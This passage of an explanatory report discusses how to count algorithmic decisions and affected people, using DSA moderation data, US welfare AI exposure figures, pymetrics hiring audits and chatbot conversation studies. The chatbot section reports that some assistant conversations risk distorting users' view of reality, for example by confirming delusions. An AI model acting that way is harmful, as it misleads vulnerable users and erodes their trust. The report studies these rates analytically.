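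The legal concept may stretch well beyond credit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing a user specific content, chosen by an online platform's systems, is an Article 22 decision, notably where it can have serious consequences. If every item in a feed qualified, a person who scrolled past 300 posts a day would be the subject of more than 100,000 decisions a year, and loan decisions would be a tiny share of the total. Counting only items with serious consequences would presumably remove most of these, but someone would first have to judge the consequences.

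Data protection law is also changing. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. Any series that uses the GDPR's definition of a decision should note which version applied in each year.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest working attempt to count decisions is made under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). An online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons and file it, without personal data, in a public database. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, which had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

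Each filing is a short form. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the platform must enter the restriction it imposed, such as removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments or suspending an account. It must specify whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, describe the facts, and give the dates of the content and of the decision. It also states whether it acted on its own initiative or after a notice from someone else. Two further fields record whether automated means detected the content (yes or no) and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

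This resembles the rule suggested for the loan, because the restriction is the decision and the detection is a fact about it. It also means that the 43% leaves out every case in which software found the post and a person ruled on it, as well as every decision that a platform marked as partially automated. If the labels are right, the share with algorithmic involvement is at least 43%, and probably a good deal higher.

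The form is looser about what counts as one decision. A single statement can carry several restrictions, and the Commission's own sample filing combines four: disabling the content, ending payments, withdrawing the service and suspending the account. A platform could file these as one statement or several. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, more than half of them from Google Shopping, and concluded that the form left platforms a lot of discretion.

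A bigger limitation is that the database has no record of content that platforms leave alone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that platforms must submit a statement when they remove or otherwise restrict access to content. They submit none when a moderator reads a complaint about a post and leaves it up, or when software scans an upload and lets it through. The 43% is therefore a share of restrictions, not of all moderation decisions. Adding the automated scans would raise it, probably close to 100%, while adding only the complaints that people read and dismissed would lower it.

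The database permits comparisons over time, which was one of the main arguments for counting decisions. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353.12 million records that the EU's eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. In the second half of 2025, eight such platforms filed 630.27 million, or about 3.4 million a day, so the filing rate hardly changed in two years. Such comparisons become harder to check over time, because the Commission takes the daily files offline after 18 months and leaves only aggregate statistics on its dashboard, which it keeps for five years. The Commission also changed the reporting form in July 2025, so some categories differ before and after that date.

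### Two counts of the same actions

The 2025 figure comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Large platforms must also publish moderation totals in transparency reports twice a year. From July 2025 these reports had to follow a common template, which made it possible to compare the two sources with a program. Trujillo and colleagues collected every statement that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed during the half-year, along with the matching reports. They then compared the two counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. In principle, these counts should match.

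| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) | Report ÷ database |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.1 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 180 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 | 1.0 |
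| X | none | 20.87 | – |

Facebook's figures differ by about 7%, which is close enough for most purposes. YouTube's figures for users' content differ by a factor of about 180, while its figures for adverts nearly agree. Someone using only the database would conclude that YouTube hardly moderates its users' videos and comments on its own initiative.

TikTok has the largest gap in number of actions, though not the largest ratio. Its report has 89.5 million more actions than the database, three times YouTube's shortfall for users' content. Across all eight platforms, the reports add up to 794 million actions and the database to 625 million, so the reports' total is 27% higher.

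The database is missing about a third of the actions in TikTok's report, and late filing explains at most part of this gap. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and its median delay between decision and filing was 17.6 days. That delay is about a tenth of the half-year, and statements arriving late from June should have offset part of the loss.

Snapchat may have misclassified some of its actions. The database lists 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed notices of illegal content from ordinary users or organisations, while the company's report lists fewer than 3,000. Even if all 1.76 million were own-initiative actions, the database would still hold only about 2.4 million own-initiative actions, compared with almost 20 million in the report.

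X files statements only about illegal content and only after a notice, so all 20.87 million of its own-initiative actions are missing from the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the statements and the report, because its statements scored worst for quality among the eight platforms while its report was among the best.

Even where the totals agree, the statements may refer to different things. More than three quarters of the statements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, concern accounts. Nearly every Pinterest statement concerns a single "pin", its word for a post. Closing an account that has a thousand posts may therefore add one to Facebook's total, while removing a thousand pins adds a thousand to Pinterest's. Dividing the totals by the number of users would not fix this, and some of the user numbers in the reports are implausible.

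### What happens to an automated share

The labels for automation are less reliable than the totals. Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its reports, but it marked none of its Facebook or Instagram statements as fully automated. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked about 99% as partially automated after detection by people, although its own report gives very high levels of solely automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as not automated but also recorded acting on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

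The share of statements reported as fully automated depends on how platforms apply these labels. TikTok's fully automated statements alone are 24% of everything the eight platforms filed. In the extreme case, if Meta had marked all of its statements as fully automated, they would have added 38 percentage points. Pinterest's partially automated statements would have added another 27 if they had been marked the same way. The share could therefore have been close to 90% without any change in how the platforms moderate.

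The 43% figure for the whole database would change less, because these eight platforms file a minority of all statements. If Meta's volume stayed the same in 2026, relabelling everything it files would raise the 43% to about 49%. But the comparison covered only social media, so it doesn't show whether the labels used by shopping sites, which file most of the remaining statements, are reliable.

Trujillo and colleagues tried to get round the problem by treating partial and full automation as one category. Facebook's two sources then roughly agreed, which suggests that Meta files as "partially automated" much of what its reports call solely automated. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube still reported far more automation in their reports than in their statements. To measure these gaps the study used Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions *p* and *q*:

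*h* = |2 arcsin √*p* − 2 arcsin √*q*|

The value of *h* runs from 0, when the proportions are equal, to π, when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's adverts *h* was 1.5, about the value for proportions of 16% and 84%. The two totals for these adverts nearly agreed, so an analyst who checked the totals and found them sound could still publish a badly wrong automated share.

A change in such a share over time is therefore weak evidence of a change in automation. A ten-point rise in a year could result from a large platform changing its labels, filing statements it had previously left out, or splitting one statement into several. Comparing each platform with itself over time helps, provided its filing practice stayed the same.

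### Common definitions and routine checks

Defenders of decision counts can reply that the errors came to light because two counts existed. The registers of systems in the United States and the Netherlands have no second source, so nobody can compute a similar table for them. Facebook filed more than 180 million statements in half a year, and its total came within a few per cent of the figure in its own report. That makes it harder to excuse the other companies on grounds of scale, although two figures from the same company can agree and still be inaccurate.

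Much of the remedy is better definitions. Trujillo and colleagues want explicit rules for when a decision is fully, partially or not automated. A workable rule might be that a decision is fully automated if no person looked at the case before the restriction took effect. Meta and TikTok would then have to label the same procedure in the same way. The rule would not cover how closely the person looked, but an auditor could check compliance against the platform's internal logs.

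The other part is routine cross-checking. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), published when the first reports on the common template appeared, notes that content categories in the reports and the database now match, so anyone can check one against the other at scale. Trujillo and colleagues made such checks for that first round and still found the gaps in the table, so matching categories are not enough. They propose using software to validate every report before publication. This would catch wrong codes and missing files, but a format check would pass any statement with "partially automated" in the right field, whatever the platform means by the term.

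A stricter version would require each platform to publish its two totals side by side and explain any difference above, say, 5%. On the 2025 figures, YouTube would have had to account for almost 30 million actions and Facebook for 12 million. The European Commission has at least begun to raise the matter with the companies. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, it met the largest platforms and search engines on 2 December 2026, and inconsistencies between the two sources were on the agenda. The participants said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

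Both sources omit most of the content that platforms check and leave up, so comparing them cannot recover those decisions. For complaints, the reports already give the number of notices received and the number of actions that followed. If each report also gave the number of items that software checked and the number that people reviewed, those two totals would supply most of the missing denominator without requiring billions of extra statements.

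## The case for counting affected people

A count of decisions doesn't show how many people bear the consequences. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used averaged tax-office figures to calculate that welfare recipients owed the government money. When ministers agreed to refund more than A$720 million, The New Daily (2020) reported about 470,000 debts, linked to about 373,000 people. A government that has to write to the victims or pay them back needs to know the number of people.

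A count of affected people includes each person once, however many times an algorithm processes them, and it can also show whether anyone still avoids algorithmic decisions. Suppose a million people each face ten decisions a year, and a tenth of all the decisions involve an algorithm. If those million algorithmic decisions are spread evenly, each person faces one. If they all concern the same 100,000 people, the other 900,000 face none. Algorithms are involved in 10% of decisions in both cases, but they affect 100% of people in the first and 10% in the second.

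### The 92 million

The best-known count of this kind comes from TechTonic Justice, an American nonprofit founded by the legal aid lawyer Kevin De Liban. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI*, published in November 2024, concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States. "Low-income" means an income below twice the federal poverty line. The report gives separate figures for twelve areas of life:

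| Area | Exposed people (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) | 73.0 |
| SNAP (help with buying food) | 42.0 |
| Housing | 39.8 |
| Employment | 32.4 |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 |
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for older people) | 16.5 |
| Schools | 13.25 |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 |
| Language services | 5.0 |
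| Domestic violence | 2.0 |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 |
| Child welfare | 0.07 |
| Sum | 266.3 |

The sum counts exposures, so a Medicaid patient who also receives SNAP and rents a flat appears three times. Dividing it by 92 million gives about 2.9 exposures per person. De Liban made the same distinction on CXOTalk's interview programme *AI FAILURE*, where he said that not everyone has all of these matters decided by AI but everyone has at least one.

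The average of 2.9 is rough because the twelve figures do not all describe the same population. The employment figure covers low-wage workers, some of whom live in households with incomes above the limit. The schools figure covers only children. For housing, TechTonic Justice gives both 16.3 million households and 39.8 million people, and mistakenly adding the household figure instead of the number of people would lower the sum to about 243 million. For disability benefits, it counts 13.8 million people, of whom 10.6 million have low incomes.

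The health figures are also hard to reconcile with the total. Medicaid and private insurance add up to 103.6 million people, 11.6 million more than the entire low-income population. Either at least that many people had both kinds of cover during the period, which is possible because people change insurance, or the figures include some people above the income limit.

TechTonic Justice seems to have reached its largest figures by counting everyone enrolled in programmes that use AI. The Nation's *We All Hate AI* puts Medicaid enrolment at 73 million and cites TechTonic Justice for the claim that every state uses AI to determine eligibility. This method needs no data on individuals, but it can't show how far the groups overlap. Depending on the overlap, the twelve figures are compatible with anything from 73 million to 92 million distinct people, or 79% to 100% of the low-income population.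 The claim that AI reaches essentially everyone depends on the 19 million people outside Medicaid all falling into some other group. That is plausible, since most of them have a job, a landlord or another insurer, but only matched records or a survey could confirm it.

The 92 million figure also depends on how AI is defined. TechTonic Justice says it uses a broad definition, which covers technology "of any level of technical sophistication" and treats AI as a descendant of decades of automation. In the interview, De Liban described an identity check that flagged unemployment claims from people who shared an address, even if they lived in different flats in the same building. A clerk could apply that rule by hand. The figure is therefore close to a count of people exposed to algorithmic involvement in the broad sense, and well above the number exposed to machine learning.

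The disability figure includes both planned and current uses of AI. The Social Security Administration lists both in its inventory, so an outsider relying on it could easily count a tool before anyone has used it. Removing the whole category lowers the sum to 255.7 million and the average to 2.8. The 92 million would change only if some people had no other exposure, so it is robust but also rather insensitive.

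### Exposed, affected and harmed

People are exposed to an algorithm if an institution uses it on a group they belong to, whether or not anyone has observed a decision about them. They are affected only if an institution has used it in a decision about them. A tenant who stays in the same flat all year may be exposed to landlords' screening software even if no landlord runs it on her. A Medicaid patient may belong to a plan that uses AI to review expensive treatments but never need such a treatment.

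Everyone affected in a given area is also exposed, so the number of people exposed is an upper bound on the number affected, but only if the list of exposed groups is complete. For housing, TechTonic Justice says that rent-setting algorithms and surveillance expose more people than the 39.8 million it counts, so that figure could undercount exposure and still exceed the number of people affected.

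Not everyone affected by an algorithm is harmed, and counts can easily mix people who were harmed with people who might be. TechTonic Justice illustrates the scale of AI with three cases: 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas whose home care was cut, 40,000 people in Michigan falsely accused of unemployment fraud, and 4 million people in Texas at risk of losing health insurance through a confusing enrolment system. The Arkansas and Michigan figures count people whom a decision harmed, while the Texas figure, which is a hundred times Michigan's, counts people whom a decision might harm.

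Counts of harmed people vary too. According to The Nation, Michigan's system accused more than 60,000 people over two years, and the state's auditor general found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. That would be about 56,000 people, compared with TechTonic Justice's 40,000. The two figures may cover different sets of cases. For example, one may include all accusations and the other only those that no official reviewed.

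Exposure is still useful despite these gaps. A school board deciding whether to buy a tool that predicts which pupils will drop out wants to know how many pupils it would cover, and nobody has been affected yet. But a campaigner or minister who quotes an exposure figure as a number of victims will overstate the harm, possibly by a factor of hundreds.

### A count that has reached everyone

If AI already reached all 92 million low-income people in 2024, the count cannot grow, but American states have kept adding AI to their welfare programmes since then. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida's legislature had budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for SNAP, and that New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on applications for unemployment benefit. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks are due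 in 2027, and Axios reports that states are giving some of the extra work to AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* says that 44 state programmes will re-examine the eligibility of millions of people by January 2027.

All of this could greatly increase the number of algorithmic decisions without adding anyone to the 92 million. The sum of exposures might not change either, because the 42 million people in the SNAP row are roughly all SNAP recipients, including those in Florida.

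A count based on enrolment could even fall as algorithms do more. If automated checks removed a million people from Medicaid, the next count would include a million fewer people, although each of them had just lost their health insurance through a decision the count was meant to cover. A count of affected people has to include those whose applications were refused and those who were removed during the year.

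A statistician can restore some of the count's sensitivity to change by defining "affected" more strictly. One option is to count only people who had algorithmic decisions in at least three areas of life, or only people for whom every decision involved an algorithm. Another is to shorten the period, because a tool that reaches everyone within a year may reach only a tenth of them in any given week, and that share can still rise.

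### From decisions to people

The most reliable way to convert a count of decisions into a count of people is to link records through a personal identifier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used four years of data from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Each applicant had a unique ID, which showed that 4,197,168 applications came from 3,372,132 people, or 1.24 applications each. Most people applied only once, but just over half a million applied more than once and sent about 1.2 million of the applications.

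Bommasani and colleagues had linked the records, so they could report one finding in three units. They looked for positions where the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants, which broadly means that it recommended them less than four-fifths as often as the group it recommended most. About 10.6% of positions met that test. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. A journalist who reported only the first figure would give readers little idea of how many Black applicants had applied to such a position.

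An identifier covers only the records its owner holds, so the pymetrics ID connects an applicant's records across pymetrics clients but not to those of an employer that uses another vendor. Even with linked records, the count depends on which stage is counted. For robodebt, *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission into the scheme, estimates that the government raised debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. Both figures differ from the 373,000 reported when the refunds were announced.

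Surveys don't need linking because each respondent is one person. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of AI-written messages with 647 participants, 72% said they had used a generative AI chatbot in the past two weeks, and 4% had used one every day. People know when they have opened a chatbot, but they often don't know that an algorithm ranked their job application. TechTonic Justice's *Resources*, a page of guides for the public and for organisations, warns that officials, landlords and employers who use AI to make decisions mostly don't announce it. A survey that asked people whether an algorithm had helped decide something about them would therefore probably produce too low a figure.

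Where no complete list exists, a statistician can estimate a total from two partial ones. Suppose legal aid offices know of 2,000 people whom a fraud-detection tool wrongly accused, an ombudsman knows of 1,500, and 300 people are on both lists. The legal aid offices have then found 300 of the ombudsman's 1,500 people, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of everyone accused, the total is 10,000. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of people on both:

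total ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

This assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. The estimate will be too low if the legal aid offices send their clients to the ombudsman, which increases the overlap, or if some victims never complain to anybody. Somebody also has to match the lists by name or number.

Linking and matching don't work on the EU's public database of moderation decisions because it holds no personal data. Trujillo and colleagues point out that nobody can tie its records to particular users or pieces of content. A thousand removals of one spammer's posts would look the same as removals of posts by a thousand people. The platforms know which users were affected because they must send each statement to the user concerned. They could publish the number of distinct accounts they restricted in each half-year without identifying anyone, although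 accounts don't correspond exactly to people.

### More users than people

The number of accounts on a platform can far exceed the number of people using it. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must report their average number of monthly users in each EU country. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

The law counts both individuals and organisations as users, so Trujillo and colleagues compared YouTube's figure with a deliberately generous ceiling. They added together every Dutch resident, every active business (8.5 million) and the average number of foreign tourists in a month (2 million). YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times that total.

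Google, which owns YouTube, does not present these figures as counts of distinct people. In *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025), Google says it counts signed-in accounts without fully removing duplicates, so someone with several accounts is counted several times. It counts signed-out sessions separately, and someone who uses several browsers can add several sessions. Google says that removing the duplicates would require tracking individuals across devices, which the law doesn't demand and which would violate the company's privacy principles.

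The same document gives 35.2 million signed-in YouTube accounts for the Netherlands in the second half of 2024, nearly twice the population. The figure then rose by a third in a year, which can't be because millions more Dutch people started using YouTube.

The EU-wide figure for 2024 looks less odd because its 459.2 million signed-in accounts are below the 487.5 million that Google gives for residents and businesses combined. Checking only the EU total would have missed the problem in the Netherlands. Any percentage of people affected will also be wrong if its denominator is a figure like the Dutch one. If moderators had restricted a million different Dutch people in a year, that would be 2% of YouTube's reported users in the Netherlands but nearly 6% of residents.

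### Small rates and many conversations

An event that is rare per decision can still affect many people if each person is involved in enough decisions. For example, heavy chatbot users have hundreds of conversations a year, any of which may shape a decision they make.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.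 The ratings measure potential rather than confirmed harm, but 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not tell one user with ten such conversations from ten users with one each, and could not say how many people those conversations would involve.

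A standard formula gives a first estimate. If an event has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of avoiding it once is 1 − *p*. If conversations are independent of each other, the chance of avoiding it in all of *n* conversations is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of experiencing it at least once is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If something happens in one conversation in a thousand (*p* = 0.001) and each user has 500 conversations (*n* = 500), or about ten a week for a year, it would reach 39% of users. At the study's rate of 0.076%, it would reach 32%.

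The same formula applies to false alarms. A fraud screen that is 99.9% accurate on legitimate payments wrongly flags one in a thousand. If the errors fall at random, 39% of customers who make 500 legitimate payments a year will have at least one flagged.

### When cases cluster

The 39% depends on every user having the same risk in every conversation, which is very unlikely for chatbots. Someone who believes the security services are following him will probably raise it again in later conversations, while someone who uses the chatbot to write code may never raise anything similar. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the patterns most often involve individual users who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

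Suppose 2% of users have a 5% risk in each conversation and the other 98% have none. The average risk per conversation is still 0.001, and a study of single transcripts would find the same rate. But after 500 conversations each, almost all of the 2% would have had at least one severe conversation, so about 2% of users would be affected instead of 39%. Clustering reduces the number of people affected but makes things worse for each of them, since they would have about 25 severe conversations each.

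OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports rates for both messages and users, which gives some evidence of how strong the clustering is. The last column below shows the share of users the formula predicts, assuming each user sends 25 messages a week.

| Possible sign of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Predicted share of users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
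| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.25% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.75% |

In each row the observed share of users is between about an eighth and a quarter of the prediction, which is what clustering would produce. The comparison is rough because OpenAI rounds its figures heavily and, for suicide, counts messages with explicit or implicit signs but only users with explicit ones. OpenAI also warns that detecting such rare events means accepting some false positives. Still, independence would require users to send only about three to seven messages a week, and a regular user can send that many in one sitting.

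A small share of users can be a large number of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying that figure by 52 could overstate the yearly total, because the same people may show signs in more than one week. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

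The outcomes of a person's job applications are also not independent. The pymetrics software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If each application had carried that risk independently, about 0.016% of people who applied for ten positions would have failed all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% did. The comparison is only approximate because some positions are harder to get than others, but no one could have seen the pattern without linking the records by person. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company turns away the same candidates. If each company rejects half of its applicants, its rejection rate is 50% whether or not the others reject the same half.

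Researchers can get linked chatbot records by asking users for them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with names and contact details removed. This sample is large enough to study ordinary use but too small to study rare events. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, about one of the 1,252 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Only the companies have enough linked records to measure such cases reliably. They could count how many accounts had one, two or ten severe conversations in a year and publish only those totals.

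## One vendor's model in many institutions: one system or hundreds?

If 300 hospitals use one vendor's model, some people would count one system because the vendor can correct every hospital's scores with a single update. Others would count 300 because a score has no effect until a hospital acts on it. Hospitals set their own thresholds for action, feed in their own records and differ in how often they override the scores, so the same model could work well in one hospital and badly in another.

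A lawsuit in California involves much the same disagreement. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and says he got none of them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Workday had objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that this was enough at a preliminary stage.

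In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of plaintiffs. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. But Workday says that, of the employers that appear in the plaintiffs' statements, 112 had enabled one of the three features and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, counting each of these employers as a deployment of the AI would overstate the number of deployments more than fivefold. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

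A court can reach a vendor in one place, wherever its customers are, which gives some support to counting its model once. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, a federal judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

None of this shows how similarly the deployments behave. To find out, a researcher needs to follow the same people through many deployments of one vendor's product, and vendors rarely let outsiders do that.

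### What pymetrics supplied to 156 employers

The vendor pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not block publication. The records can be counted in at least six ways:

| Unit | Number | Applications per unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vendor | 1 | 4,197,168 |
| Employers | 156 | 26,905 |
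| Models | 555 | 7,562 |
| Positions | 1,746 | 2,404 |
| Applicants | 3,372,132 | 1.24 |
| Applications | 4,197,168 | 1 |

A position is the closest thing here to a deployment, because it is one model in use at one employer for one purpose.

Each applicant played 12 or 16 games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. For each client, pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". An employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which of its staff to use as examples. Some employers saw the result as a yes or no, others as one of three colours or five bands.

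All the employers used the same games and training method, but the training examples and the use of the result varied by employer. Different employers rarely had identical models. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models shared by at least two employers, and 142 pairs of employers with a model in common, out of 12,090 possible pairs. They may have missed some, since pymetrics could have given the same model two different IDs. By the strictest definition, which counts only identical models as the same system, pymetrics supplied hundreds of systems.

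### One disparity in three units

The four-fifths test for adverse impact also requires that the gap be too large to be due to chance. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, so anyone who treated the vendor as one system would find no adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as US guidelines require for employers, and found it in dozens of them:

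| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 47 of 883 (5.32%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.70%) | 105,118 (18.53%) |
| Missing recommendations | 11,513 (7.45%) | 29,320 (3.75%) |

The percentages in the last row are shares of all the group's applications. Missing recommendations are the extra recommendations that applicants to these positions would have received if they had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group.

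Pooling can hide a disparity because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could be equal.

For Black applicants, the share of applications is higher than the share of positions because the affected positions were large. They drew about 488 applications each from Black applicants, while the other positions tested drew at most 166. Part of that difference comes from the test, since a gap of a given size is easier to tell from chance when more people have applied, and small positions with an equally large gap would often pass. The result also depends on how strict the test is. When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. The figure of 82 is corrected for this, and without the correction it would be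 136, or 17.6%.

The share is even higher when counting people. Someone who applied to three positions, one of them affected, counts as an affected applicant even though only a third of their applications were affected.

The 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data on race to test for this group. Applying it to all 1,746 positions would wrongly give 185, more than twice the number found. The study's appendix calls the 82 positions "biased models", but 555 models served the 1,746 positions, so some of the 82 may share a model, which would make the number of biased models smaller. The 36,921 people all applied to an affected position, but at most about 11,500 of them lost a recommendation because of it. All these counts are probably too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

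The choice of unit has legal consequences. New York City's guidance on its bias audits lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately. Counting a vendor's model as one system can also hurt the people it seems to favour. Mobley's lawyers need Workday to count as one system so that thousands of applicants can sue together, but they must then show a disparity across the whole group. If Workday's results for older applicants looked like pymetrics' results for Black applicants, the pooled figures might show very little disparity.

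### Testing whether applications are independent

Adverse impact concerns groups, but whether there is one system or many also matters to individual applicants. If 156 employers judge separately, an applicant rejected by one can reasonably hope for a better result from the next, but if the vendor has in effect already decided, applying again achieves nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed rate of total rejection with the rate that separate judgements would produce. Suppose Ann applies to positions X, Y and Z. The observed rate is the share of people like Ann whom all three turn down. For the baseline, imagine three unrelated people, one applying to X, one to Y and one to Z, and ask how often all three fail. If the rejection rates of the positions are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₖ, the baseline for one applicant is:

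*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ

The study averages this over all applicants who applied to *k* positions. The baseline uses each position's real rejection rate, so applying to several very selective employers raises both the baseline and the observed rate, and is not mistaken for correlation.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. For ten positions, the rates were the 4% and 0.016% mentioned earlier. Among people who applied to four positions, about 10% received a negative recommendation from the software for all four, while the same rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8% gives about 3%.

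These results can be turned into an answer to "one or many". Let *m* be the number of truly independent applications that would carry the same risk of total rejection:

*m* = log(observed rate) ÷ log(0.418)

For four applications, *m* is 2.6, and for ten it is 3.7. If the vendor were strictly one system, *m* would be 1 however often a person applied, and if it were many separate systems, *m* would equal the number of applications. The actual values fall between these limits, and each further application to a pymetrics client added less to *m* than the one before.

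The 4% figure is weak evidence on its own. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, and fewer than 2% of all applicants applied to four or more. People who keep applying through the same vendor may also differ from other applicants, perhaps because they keep being rejected. The overall evidence is stronger, because the excess appears at every number of applications, including among the 368,192 people who applied to two positions.

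Because there were too few repeat applicants, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. They got usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful would have received recommendations from 52 models, so the vendor had no blacklist in the literal sense. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew models at random from those each person might plausibly have encountered, meaning models that had scored other people who shared an application with that person. With those models, a person would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

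### A comparison with 108 companies

A natural objection is that employers agree with each other anyway. If they all want experienced staff, inexperienced applicants will fail everywhere without any shared software. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ran the same test on an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which ones got a call back. These rows come from the results:

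| Applications | Invented applicants | Total rejection predicted by chance | Observed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The gaps are small and go in both directions, and the difference between the two columns is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlation in the pymetrics data comes from centralised algorithmic screening and not from hiring in general.

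That inference is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, to isolate the effect of race, sex and age. The researchers then treated two résumés as one applicant if they matched on eleven characteristics, such as name and membership of certain clubs. Since these applicants hardly differed in quality, even employers who agreed perfectly about what makes a good applicant would have had little reason to favour the same ones. The real people who played the pymetrics games did differ in quality, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs. The study has no independent measure of quality to check this.

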